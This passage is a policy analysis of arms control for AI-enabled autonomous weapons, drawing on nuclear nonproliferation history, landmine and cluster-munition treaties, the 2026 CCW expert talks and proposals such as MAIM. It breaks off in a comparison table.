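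The approach also fails if a group can get its weapons directly from a factory. Russell says so, and concludes that the major powers should support a treaty against autonomous weapons instead of blocking one. His main point doesn't depend on such a treaty, though. Because the code is public, it is unrealistic to keep every autonomous weapon from every group, but there are still good reasons to make it hard to assemble a thousand of them.

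### Can armed groups accept limits themselves?

Some armed groups have accepted limits on landmines. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, offers armed groups a written pledge because they cannot join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Signatories promise never to use, make, acquire or transfer these mines, to help clear them, and to let Geneva Call check their compliance, including through visits. The canton of Geneva countersigns and keeps each pledge. More than 50 groups have signed.

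A few signatories have done much more than sign. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by 2019. Armed groups rarely admit inspectors, but in 2009 the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines let a mission led by Geneva Call investigate accusations that it had laid mines. However, most signatories hoped to govern and wanted recognition, and many groups that never signed still lay mines.

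A similar pledge could forbid attacks on people that no human has ordered. Geneva Call's definition of a mine would be a useful starting point because it depends on what a device does, not how it was built. It covers any device that a victim's presence or touch sets off, including improvised ones. Groups might also find it easy to give up a weapon they don't yet have. The FLA, which has a spokesman and a publicly named drone unit and wants to run its own territory, would be a more plausible signatory than the Islamic State.

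Checking an armed group's compliance would be much harder for AI weapons than it was for the Polisario's mines, which the group could blow up in front of witnesses. Neither an armed group nor a state could prove that it had deleted a model, and an armed group would be very unlikely to invite outsiders to examine its drones during a war. Governments may also object that a signing ceremony makes their enemies look respectable.

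Armed groups in a civil war must already obey the basic laws of war, even if they have signed no agreement. *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* (2022) starts from this duty. It traces how autonomous weapons could reach a group, including likely suppliers and transport routes, and then examines what makes violations more likely once the group has them. The second question deserves more attention than it gets, because some groups will probably obtain these weapons whatever suppliers do. A commander who hopes to govern a town has a reason not to use them indiscriminately there, and a pledge would give mediators a specific commitment to hold that commander to.

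## Whether restraint by major powers slows the spread to others

Russell wants the major powers to support a treaty on autonomous weapons because armed groups could otherwise get the weapons directly from factories. His argument assumes that limits on the major powers also keep weapons from everyone else. Nuclear specialists call this assumption "linkage", and diplomats have argued about it since the 1960s. If it holds for AI weapons, a major power has a selfish reason to restrain itself. If it doesn't, the major powers could give up weapons without slowing their spread, or keep their own and still stop others from getting them.

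### Three premises

For AI weapons, the argument runs as follows:

1. The major powers' programmes make AI weapons cheaper and better.
2. Others then obtain the improved weapons by purchase, theft, capture or imitation.
3. Other states judge which weapons are acceptable partly by what the major powers do.

Restraint by the major powers should therefore slow the spread. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing from the Finnish research institute FIIA, similarly warns, based on the nuclear arms race, that unrestrained competition in AI will hasten the spread of unsafe technology.

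#### Who improves the weapons

The major powers' armed forces drive only part of the technology's development. Modern image recognition took off in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a model on two gaming graphics cards. Civilian companies make most of the small cameras, processors and quadcopters. Scharre and Lamberth report that sceptics of AI arms control think limits on armies will not hold the technology back, because civilian developers lead. Smaller states at war have also advanced it. Ukrainian firms developed drones that steer themselves through jamming, and Iran developed the Shahed.

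Major powers still contribute money and factories. Russia adopted the Shahed drone and now builds it in large numbers. Only the richest states can afford weapons such as uncrewed combat aircraft.

How much restraint by major powers slows the spread depends on how many other developers there are. Suppose ten developers, three of them major powers, are working on the same improvement, and each has a 10% chance per year of letting it reach outsiders. The chance that it gets out in a given year is 65%. If the three major powers never develop it, the chance is still 52%, and the average wait rises only from about a year and a half to just under two years. If there are only four developers, three of them major powers, the same restraint cuts the annual chance from 34% to 10%, and the average wait rises from about three years to ten.

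These figures are invented, but vehicle-recognition software is clearly closer to the first case, because it spreads from many sources, while uncrewed combat aircraft are closer to the second.

#### How the weapons reach others

A major power can stop selling a weapon and still keep as many as it likes, so the spread of weapons through sales is a reason for export rules, not for vertical restraint.

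Other states and armed groups can steal, capture or copy a weapon for as long as it exists. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 drone in 2011 and later displayed drones that closely resembled it. An army that used fewer AI weapons would lose fewer to its enemies. But a cap on numbers would do little to prevent theft of the software, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. To rule out such theft, a major power would have to refrain from developing the model at all, which is much more than most proposals would require.

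#### Whether others follow the example

More than 160 states joined the 1997 landmine treaty, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Many states will evidently accept a limit that the major powers reject. The five states on Russia's border that recently left the treaty were reacting more to the danger Russia posed than to its bad example, but a major power's conduct still led them to abandon a limit they had already accepted.

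This suggests that a major power's restraint should have the most influence on nearby states that it threatens, and little influence elsewhere. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia verifiably kept might persuade Poland to do without them, but it would probably make no difference to Azerbaijan, Armenia or an armed group in the Sahel.

### The argument that major powers cannot hold back

Governments that refuse limits often argue that others will acquire AI weapons anyway, so a major power that held back would leave itself exposed. Dodge and Hochberg make this argument about China. To apply it to smaller states and armed groups, a government also has to show that the AI weapons it wants would help against them. The judgements that follow are rough.

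| AI weapon | Use against armed groups or smaller states | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Guns and interceptors that stop drones and missiles | Protecting ships and bases | Strong |
| Cheap one-way attack drones | Striking many targets without using up expensive missiles | Moderate, but a person can choose fixed targets before launch |
| Drones that find and attack people or vehicles by themselves | Fighting where jamming cuts the pilot's link | Strong for Russia in Ukraine, weak against groups that cannot jam |
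| Uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with piloted jets | Attacking modern air defences | Weak, because few such opponents have them |
| Large swarms for the Taiwan Strait | None | The opponent is another major power |

The case for autonomous weapons is strongest for defences, because a sailor has only seconds to react to an incoming missile. In January 2024 an American destroyer used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi missile in the Red Sea. But most proposed bans would allow these defensive weapons, since they attack missiles and drones, not people. A major power needs a way to shoot down an armed group's autonomous drone, and it already has many ways to retaliate, so it doesn't need such a drone merely because the group has one.

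When the United States and China argue that others will not stop developing AI weapons, they mostly mean each other. An agreement between them could address that problem if they could verify it. Russia is the main exception among the major powers, because it is fighting Ukraine, a smaller state with a large drone industry.

If the United States gave up a weapon, an ally that relies on American protection might build its own. Nuclear scholars call this "reverse linkage". Jeffrey Knopf discusses it in *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (Belfer Center, 2013), a summary of his research for policymakers. He reports from an earlier project that protected states tend to focus on their relationship with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and whether Washington consults them, rather than on the size of the American arsenal. Allies may respond to American restraint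 on AI weapons in a similar way, although a country such as Poland has reasons to want its own drones whatever Washington does.

### The NPT as a bargain

The negotiators of the NPT could not force the nuclear powers to disarm or other states to give up the right to build a bomb. As the Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains, the rules had to serve the core interests of states without nuclear weapons while tolerating, "at least temporarily", existing arsenals. States without the bomb agreed not to acquire it in return for civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament.

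Many states without nuclear weapons believe that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) describes both sides of the dispute at that year's NPT review conference. The United States and Russia had eliminated about 38,000 warheads since 1986, when they had almost 70,000 between them. Critics replied that Russia still had roughly 6,000 long-range warheads ready for use and the United States 7,200, hardly changed since 1996, and that the START treaties did not require either country to destroy warheads. A leaked document showed American officials assuring Russia that both countries would keep "large, diversified, viable arsenals" for at least another decade.

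The 2000 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty approved 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including a ban on nuclear tests. The United States has still not ratified the test ban treaty. New START, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, has lapsed without a successor.

#### Whether the broken promise has led to spread

According to the Carnegie Endowment article, frustration alone is unlikely to make a country build a bomb, but it poses a more indirect danger. Washington needs other governments to apply export controls and sanctions, and they may be less willing to help a country that breaks its own promises.

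In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf compares arguments for and against a link between disarmament by the nuclear powers and nonproliferation by other states. The arguments concern security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and he finds that none applies everywhere. A state that fears only a regional rival may not care what the nuclear powers do, unless that rival is one of them. Indian leaders, for example, often cite China's bomb as a reason for India's.

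Knopf considers unfairness the most important link between disarmament and non-proliferation. Psychological research shows that people react strongly when someone breaks a bargain. A government that feels cheated might refuse to support stricter inspections, even if they would make it safer. He concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament should help non-proliferation, though probably only modestly.

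Critics reply that the United States and Russia made deep cuts without a visible rise in support for non-proliferation. Knopf answers that other states pay less attention to numbers than to whether the nuclear powers intend to keep their weapons indefinitely. He may be right, but his answer makes linkage hard to test, because anyone can blame a disappointing result on a lack of sincere commitment. He also reached his conclusion by weighing arguments rather than by measuring what states did after each cut.

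The recent conferences give linkage only limited support. In May 2026 the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle this time was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused to accept. In 2022 Russia objected to text about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and in 2015 the dispute was over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The conference president said other sections of the 2026 draft also caused difficulties, so resentment over disarmament may have contributed. But full compliance with the disarmament promise would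 not have settled the dispute about Iran.

### What smaller states object to

The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has made the linkage argument its official position. In April 2026 its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) told the NPT conference that non-proliferation "derives its legitimacy from the larger objective of nuclear disarmament" and called the modernisation of nuclear arsenals a violation of the treaty. A week later the movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) asked for non-proliferation and disarmament work to proceed in parallel.

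American allies share part of the complaint. In a working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Japan and several partners found progress inadequate, particularly on disarmament.

At a CCW meeting in Geneva, the Non-Aligned Movement (2024) affirmed every state's right to acquire, make, import and export conventional weapons for self-defence, and opposed undue restrictions on their transfer. It accused some leading producers of advanced weapons of trying to limit simpler ones, such as rifles, and rejected these "double standards". It wanted the most sophisticated and destructive weapons to be dealt with first. The complaint was about small arms, but it would apply equally to a rule that stopped poor countries from buying autonomous drones while rich ones kept building them.

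The same statement called for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with prohibitions and regulations, and said that voluntary codes could not replace it. It listed the "technology gap amongst States" among the matters for negotiators to consider. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025) added that the UN should discuss military AI with every member taking part "on equal footing". A private understanding between Washington and Beijing would not meet that standard.

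So the bloc opposes limits on AI weapons only when they apply solely to states without such weapons. A universal ban would satisfy the demand for equality, but it would also deprive small armies of a cheap defence, and the statements do not resolve that conflict.

Joint statements also conceal differences among the bloc's members. India and Iran build their own military drones, while Belarus and North Korea have voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. A joint statement is therefore better evidence of what members will say together than of what each would sign.

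### Civilian AI as the other half of a bargain

The NPT's offer of civilian technology still matters to its members. The Non-Aligned Movement insists on every state's right to the full nuclear fuel cycle, including the steps that can also produce bomb material. A similar bargain for AI might give states that renounce certain weapons better access to advanced chips, data centres and models.

Governments already withhold these things, so a promise of access would have some value. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Jones draws a parallel between AI exports and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of states that coordinates controls on nuclear exports. The parallel suggests that suppliers could give preferred treatment to buyers that accept limits, as well as withhold exports.

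But much of what a small state wants is already available without conditions, such as open-weight models it can download for its farms or hospitals. By giving up autonomous drones, it would gain only the more advanced systems, and a state with a hostile neighbour would probably refuse that exchange.

Civilian technology can also help a weapons programme. The United States began its "Atoms for Peace" programme in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, notes in *Article Review Forum 68* (introduced by Maddux, 2017) that scholars often regard the programme as having helped proliferation. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

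This danger is less serious for small drones than the nuclear precedent suggests, because their vision models need so little computing that a new data centre would hardly improve them. For the same reason, the offer gives little leverage, since cutting off the data centre would not disable the drones. The danger is greater for large planning and intelligence models, which need the same chips as civilian models.

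Enforcement would also be difficult. IAEA inspectors can check whether a reactor's fuel is still there, but they have no similar way to find out what a country has trained its drones to do. A supplier that discovered a violation could at least cut off access to computing or models hosted on its own servers. Buyers would know of that risk, since Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026. A developing country might reasonably hesitate to give up a weapon in return for a service that another government can switch off.

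A bargain in which the major powers share civilian AI technology would therefore make more sense in return for limits on the use of large military models than in return for giving up cheap drones. Even then, the complaint about double standards would remain, because the major powers would keep their own weapons.

### Keeping others out without disarming

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains the NPT's success without relying on disarmament. It combines two rival accounts of the treaty, as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else and as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty needed both coercion and willing acceptance. Most states complied because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, which left the superpowers only a few holdouts to coerce, and they shared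 the burden of doing so.

An invented example shows why the number of holdouts matters. Suppose stopping the spread is worth 10 to each superpower, and coercing each holdout takes resources worth 2, which they split equally. With five holdouts, each superpower would use resources worth 5 and have a net gain of 5. With 30 holdouts, each would have to use resources worth 30, so neither would try. If one superpower courts the holdouts instead, the other has to supply all the resources and may still fail.

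The theory also offers a reason the treaty came so late. In the 1950s and early 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. Then France and China became more difficult allies once they had nuclear weapons, and both superpowers changed their minds. Coe and Vaynman find that from then on, both pressed states to join the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity and refused to help would-be nuclear powers. They tested the theory on data on how the superpowers reacted to states that did not join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

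In Maddux's forum, Cold War historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this motive for the superpowers' collusion. In his view, Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. Nuti concludes that both superpowers put non-proliferation aside when something else was more urgent. His objection weakens the explanation for the collusion but does not affect the evidence that it happened.

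The timing of NPT membership fits poorly with linkage, because well over a hundred states had joined by 1986, when the superpowers' arsenals were at their peak. Horizontal limits can evidently work for decades without vertical restraint, at least when the superpowers cooperate and promise to disarm eventually. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, that promise could still have value, because it may have helped persuade most states to comply.

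#### Whether major powers would collude over AI weapons

The conditions for major powers to collude in limiting the spread of drones are mostly absent. Too many states want drones for defence, and too many can build them. The major powers also still gain from arming their clients, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons before the mid-1960s. China sells weapons to Pakistan, and the United States has relaxed its rules on exporting large drones.

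Relations between the powers are another obstacle. The political scientist Julia Macdonald asks in Maddux's forum whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in colluding with the United States. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 brief, argues that competition is eroding the cooperation that supported nuclear non-proliferation, and that a three-way nuclear arms race is likely to speed up the spread of nuclear weapons. If the powers can't maintain their cooperation on nuclear weapons, they are unlikely to begin cooperating on drones.

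Major powers could change their minds about the spread of AI weapons once their clients have them, as France and China did about nuclear weapons. A smaller state with long-range drones can attack its patron's rival and draw the patron into a war it did not choose. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 carried some of that risk, because it hit part of Russia's nuclear force.

The major powers could probably collude more easily against armed groups than against smaller states. All three have suffered terrorist attacks, and few governments openly defend a right to arm terrorists. The three would find it much easier to agree to keep large drone swarms from the Islamic State than to agree on which countries may buy drones. They would still disagree about groups that one of them, or a close partner, supports.

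### Norms and expert communities

*How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, examines what nuclear history implies for military AI. Maas argues that norms can slow or counter the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions, and that organised communities of experts can set arms control in motion. Related work states explicitly that norms help against horizontal proliferation and that small groups of experts can help to curb vertical proliferation.

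The case for norms starts with nuclear weapons, which have spread less than people predicted. In the 1960s people expected 20 to 25 states to have them soon, but only nine do today, although more than 30 have explored the option. Scheinman (2021) lists several explanations from scholars, including a widely shared norm, cooperation between major powers and American promises to defend allies. The difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium must also have helped. Nobody can measure how much each factor contributed, so the nuclear record shows that spread is not inevitable, but not that a norm alone could prevent it.

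Limiting the spread of AI weapons would have to depend more on a norm against them, because software does not require scarce material and the major powers are not cooperating much. Unlike other controls, a norm reduces the desire to have a weapon. A government that considers a weapon shameful may choose not to acquire it, even when anyone can download the code.

But norms are easier to establish against weapons that armies rarely use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but armies in Ukraine routinely use drones with AI guidance, so a general norm against AI weapons seems unattainable. A norm against autonomous attacks on people is more plausible, because there are few confirmed cases so far and most governments say they want rules. It would be more vulnerable than the nuclear norm, since a violation could be hard to prove.

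The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles is the usual example of what experts can achieve. American scientists and strategists developed the idea that such defences would push both sides to build more missiles, and discussed it with Soviet colleagues at private conferences before Moscow accepted it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. However, this is one favourable case, and both governments also had financial reasons to avoid an arms race.

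This lesson applies to software better than the one about norms, because persuading a government depends less on how easily a weapon can spread. American and Chinese experts could agree on which uses of AI are most likely to start a war by accident, even if neither side can inspect the other's code. Their governments would still have to listen, and many leading specialists work for companies that sell to those governments' armed forces.

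In his remaining lesson, Maas expects many military uses of AI to stay prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce even when everyone follows the rules. He therefore considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. If he is right, a major power has reason to keep some systems out of its own forces even if no smaller state does the same.

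## Proposals that bind major powers and limit everyone else

The Non-Aligned Movement opposes limits that apply only to states without AI weapons, while the major powers have refused binding limits on the weapons they are developing. In response, some proposals would give every state the same duties. Others would let the major powers keep their weapons, or rely on those powers to restrain each other with threats, and focus on keeping the technology from everyone else.

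### The same duties for every state

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty with the same rules for all armies. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of a mine. States could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. To illustrate the risk of allowing other targets, the ICRC describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon sent to destroy the bus might strike after the soldiers had left.

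The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could attack people by itself without a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that armed groups could acquire or modify such weapons, and that criminals and terrorists might use them. The ban is therefore meant both to stop the major powers from building the weapons and to leave fewer of them for others to buy, steal or copy.

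The proposed clause forbids states to "develop and use" these weapons but does not mention selling them. A state that obeyed it would have none to sell, but it could still sell drones that hunt vehicles, and the buyer could retrain them to hunt people. A treaty would need a separate clause on transfer to cover such sales.

#### What the CCW experts agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, the CCW's group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. The group had drafted a clause on transfer, but its chair removed it the day before they finished. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judges that the final report understates the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

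The experts define a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator's intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) shows how broad this could be. The new wording drops earlier drafts' requirement that the components be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery doesn't need. If any of several sensors in a network can spot the target and any of several programs can confirm it, the components that make up the weapon could change from one attack to the next. The drafters of any later treaty banning transfers would have to decide whether the ban covered the sale of one of those sensors or programs.

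The chair also recorded how the group understood the definition, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing day. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The group distinguished a class of targets, from which the system chooses what or whom to attack, from a specific group that soldiers have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that attacks a class counts as autonomous, which implies that one sent against a chosen formation may not. This would give armies a strong incentive to describe their attacks as aimed at specific formations.

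The clause on transfer was narrow to begin with. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, would have required states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). States could have kept a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. A drone swarm that one army could use lawfully in an empty desert would have passed this test, so the clause would have let its maker sell it to anyone.

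This appears to be the clause that the chair removed on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, gives his reasons. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia, which lost a war in 2020 to an army with imported drones, said it would have welcomed something on the transfer of such weapons and the risk of their diversion.

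The December draft contained nothing on acquisition by terrorists. CCW members had endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. Under one of these, a state that develops or acquires such a weapon should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining it. This principle is far weaker than the duties in Resolution 1540, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

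The experts were more specific about how these weapons could be used. Their December draft included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. States would have had to review any change that significantly affected how a weapon picks its targets, including many software updates. But each state would have conducted its own reviews, and sharing information about them would have been voluntary. The ICRC objected that a later draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, and did not ban weapons aimed at people.

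Türkiye, which exports armed drones, joined the consensus but put on record its reading that the elements create no new legal obligations, do not require constant human control in every phase of an attack, and do not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Russia wants each state to decide what form human control should take, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. A major power could endorse the elements on these terms and continue its programmes unchanged.

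### A temporary halt with measures against spread

The roadmap *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019) suggests a five-year, renewable moratorium on the development, deployment, transfer and use of lethal anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It came from experts who disagreed about a ban. Stuart Russell supports one, while the roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

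The proposed moratorium has generous exceptions for weapons that attack vehicles, and possibly for some human-supervised defences of bases. It would also allow drones to hunt particular people whom a human has chosen, within a limited area and period. These exceptions would make it easier for a major power to join, but also easier to cheat, because a drone that can find one named person can probably be reprogrammed to find anyone in a certain uniform.

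The roadmap deals with this problem partly through weapon design. States would keep the firing circuit separate from the onboard computer, make operators identify themselves before using a weapon, and keep tamper-proof records of attacks. They would also declare how many autonomous weapons they own and avoid designs that a software update would make illegal. To reduce the risk of accidental war, they would not let autonomous weapons fire first without a person's explicit permission.

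To limit proliferation, the roadmap recommends controls on large sales of robots that could serve as weapons, with customer checks like those Russell wants for drones. Complying states would get easier access to unclassified AI software, data and safety methods. This incentive is a smaller version of the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear technology, and open-weight models have made it less valuable since 2019.

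A time limit lets states try a rule before committing to it permanently, but it also gives them a convenient date to leave. Russia and Ukraine would probably not have agreed to renew a five-year moratorium begun in 2020, because by 2025 they were competing to field drones that could operate despite jamming.

Two earlier moratoria suggest which parts of the roadmap have the best chance. In 1992 the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines for one year, then extended the halt, and dozens of countries introduced similar limits before there was a treaty. These exporters gave up a modest trade. By contrast, the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 covered something the nuclear powers thought they needed against each other. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing with a long series of explosions it had prepared in advance. Such preparation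 would be even easier to hide for AI weapons, because a state could train its models during the moratorium and store them.

### Nonproliferation first, and perhaps a ban later

A piece listed by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reverses the usual order. GovAI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated* argues for starting with horizontal arms control, through a legal regime that would:

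- require safety features that prevent people from copying a weapon's software;
- identify classes of software that nobody should publish;
- restrict transfers of sophisticated hardware;
- make it a crime to help the weapons spread, including by financing critical materials.

The practical argument for this order is that a nonproliferation regime would slow the spread of advanced systems, though the piece acknowledges that it could not stop people from developing basic ones independently. Major powers would have less reason to block such a regime than to block a ban, since they could keep their own weapons. The regime would also address software directly, unlike the Arms Trade Treaty.

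Like other controls on suppliers, these measures would work better on factory-made weapons than on homemade ones. The hardest part would be deciding which software to keep private, because the vision models that could guide a cheap drone are also used to sort parcels and count cattle. A list of software to keep private might reasonably include programs that coordinate attacks by hundreds of drones. These programs have few civilian uses, though software for drone light shows has some of the same functions.

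The regime would also revive the complaint about double standards. The piece suggests adding a prohibition to the regime, and cites the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a precedent. That treaty came almost half a century after the NPT, largely because states without nuclear weapons had lost patience with those that had them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. The precedent shows that a ban can coexist with a nonproliferation regime, but not that the ban will restrain the major powers.

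If a ban might never follow, smaller states would need a reason to want the nonproliferation regime on its own. One possible reason, from Coe and Vaynman's account of the NPT, is that a state may accept a limit if its neighbours accept it too. This could persuade two rivals that both fear an expensive race in autonomous drones, but not a state whose main fear is a major power.

### Sabotage between powers, denial to everyone else

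In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect major powers to restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Fujimoto and Benz describe as a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to one state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage.

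Suppose one power begins training a system that could give it lasting superiority, and a rival's spies notice. The rival might hack the project to spoil the training and, if that failed, attack the data centre or its power supply. Each side knows the other could do this, so neither tries to gain such superiority. The three authors believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They recommend making the arrangement more stable by agreeing on how sabotage might escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

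The other half of the strategy is denying dangerous capabilities to terrorists and other "rogue actors". Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they do nuclear material, protect model weights from theft, and have AI companies screen customers and build safeguards into their models. Powers that distrust each other could share this aim, the same common interest that made superpower collusion over nuclear weapons possible.

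Critics have objected most strongly to the deterrence half, mainly over timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined a bid for AI dominance, so a rival may not recognise one until it is too late, or may see one where there is none and attack an ordinary commercial project. Defenders of the strategy reply that nuclear deterrence has also involved vague thresholds. That is true, but nuclear powers could usually wait for an attack before retaliating, while MAIM requires states to strike first, based on intelligence about someone else's research.

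Sabotage may also achieve little. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and many historians think the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. In both cases the target country was much weaker than a major power. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear-armed states, so threats to attack one may not be believed. If they are, each side has a reason to scatter and bury its data centres, which would make the monitoring described earlier harder.

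A more basic limitation for AI weapons is that the strategy addresses the most advanced AI and encourages states to strengthen their armed forces with AI in other ways. A major power could field a hundred thousand autonomous drones without this counting as a bid for dominance under MAIM. The measures on chips and weights would not restrict the small vision models inside those drones either.

### A treaty among willing states

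The CCW's November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. States have twice moved negotiations outside the CCW after a failure of this kind. In May 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when it didn't get them. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

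Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It began in early 2007, after a CCW conference failed to agree on negotiations, and produced a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. More than 100 states have joined. Both treaties ban the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapon, so they serve as both vertical and horizontal arms control for their members. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

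The two treaties have nevertheless influenced states that stayed out. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, after orders had fallen and export approvals had become hard to get. Banks in some member countries had also stopped investing in companies that made these weapons.

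The war in Ukraine showed the limits of this influence. A major power outside a treaty can undermine it by threatening a member or by arming one. Russia used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from 2023 and approved a supply of anti-personnel mines in November 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty. Ukraine later announced that it was suspending its obligations under that treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, before several of Russia's neighbours withdrew from the landmine treaty.

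#### Who would join

A treaty on autonomous weapons has many potential members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count from the November conference. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts states that were ready to use the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations. But support for a treaty does not necessarily mean willingness to negotiate one outside the CCW. Speaking for 42 of these states in September 2025, Brazil said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW".

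Several governments argue for keeping the talks in the CCW. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, and Russia said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has an interest in keeping the talks there because it benefits from its veto. Still, the CCW is the only forum of this kind where the United States, China and Russia all take part in drafting the rules. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, but the states with the largest programmes would not take part in it.

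The UN General Assembly offers a middle course. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and a few days later the General Assembly adopted it by a vote. The same procedure would let the major powers take part in negotiations without being able to block a treaty, though they could still decline to join it.

Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions also had advantages that campaigners against AI weapons lack, such as photographs of injured farmers and children, and stocks that a state could visibly destroy. But a treaty on AI weapons could take effect before most of its members had any, so they would have less to give up.

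### How the designs compare

The table describes each design as its supporters intend it to work. The treaty among willing states is assumed to have rules like those on mines and cluster munitions.

| Design | Whom it restrains | What it limits | How others could check | Who loses technology access | Why a party might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties for every state | All members, including major powers if they join | Autonomous weapons aimed at people, and the targets of other autonomous weapons | Mostly each state's own reviews | All members equally | Equal treatment and protection of civilians |
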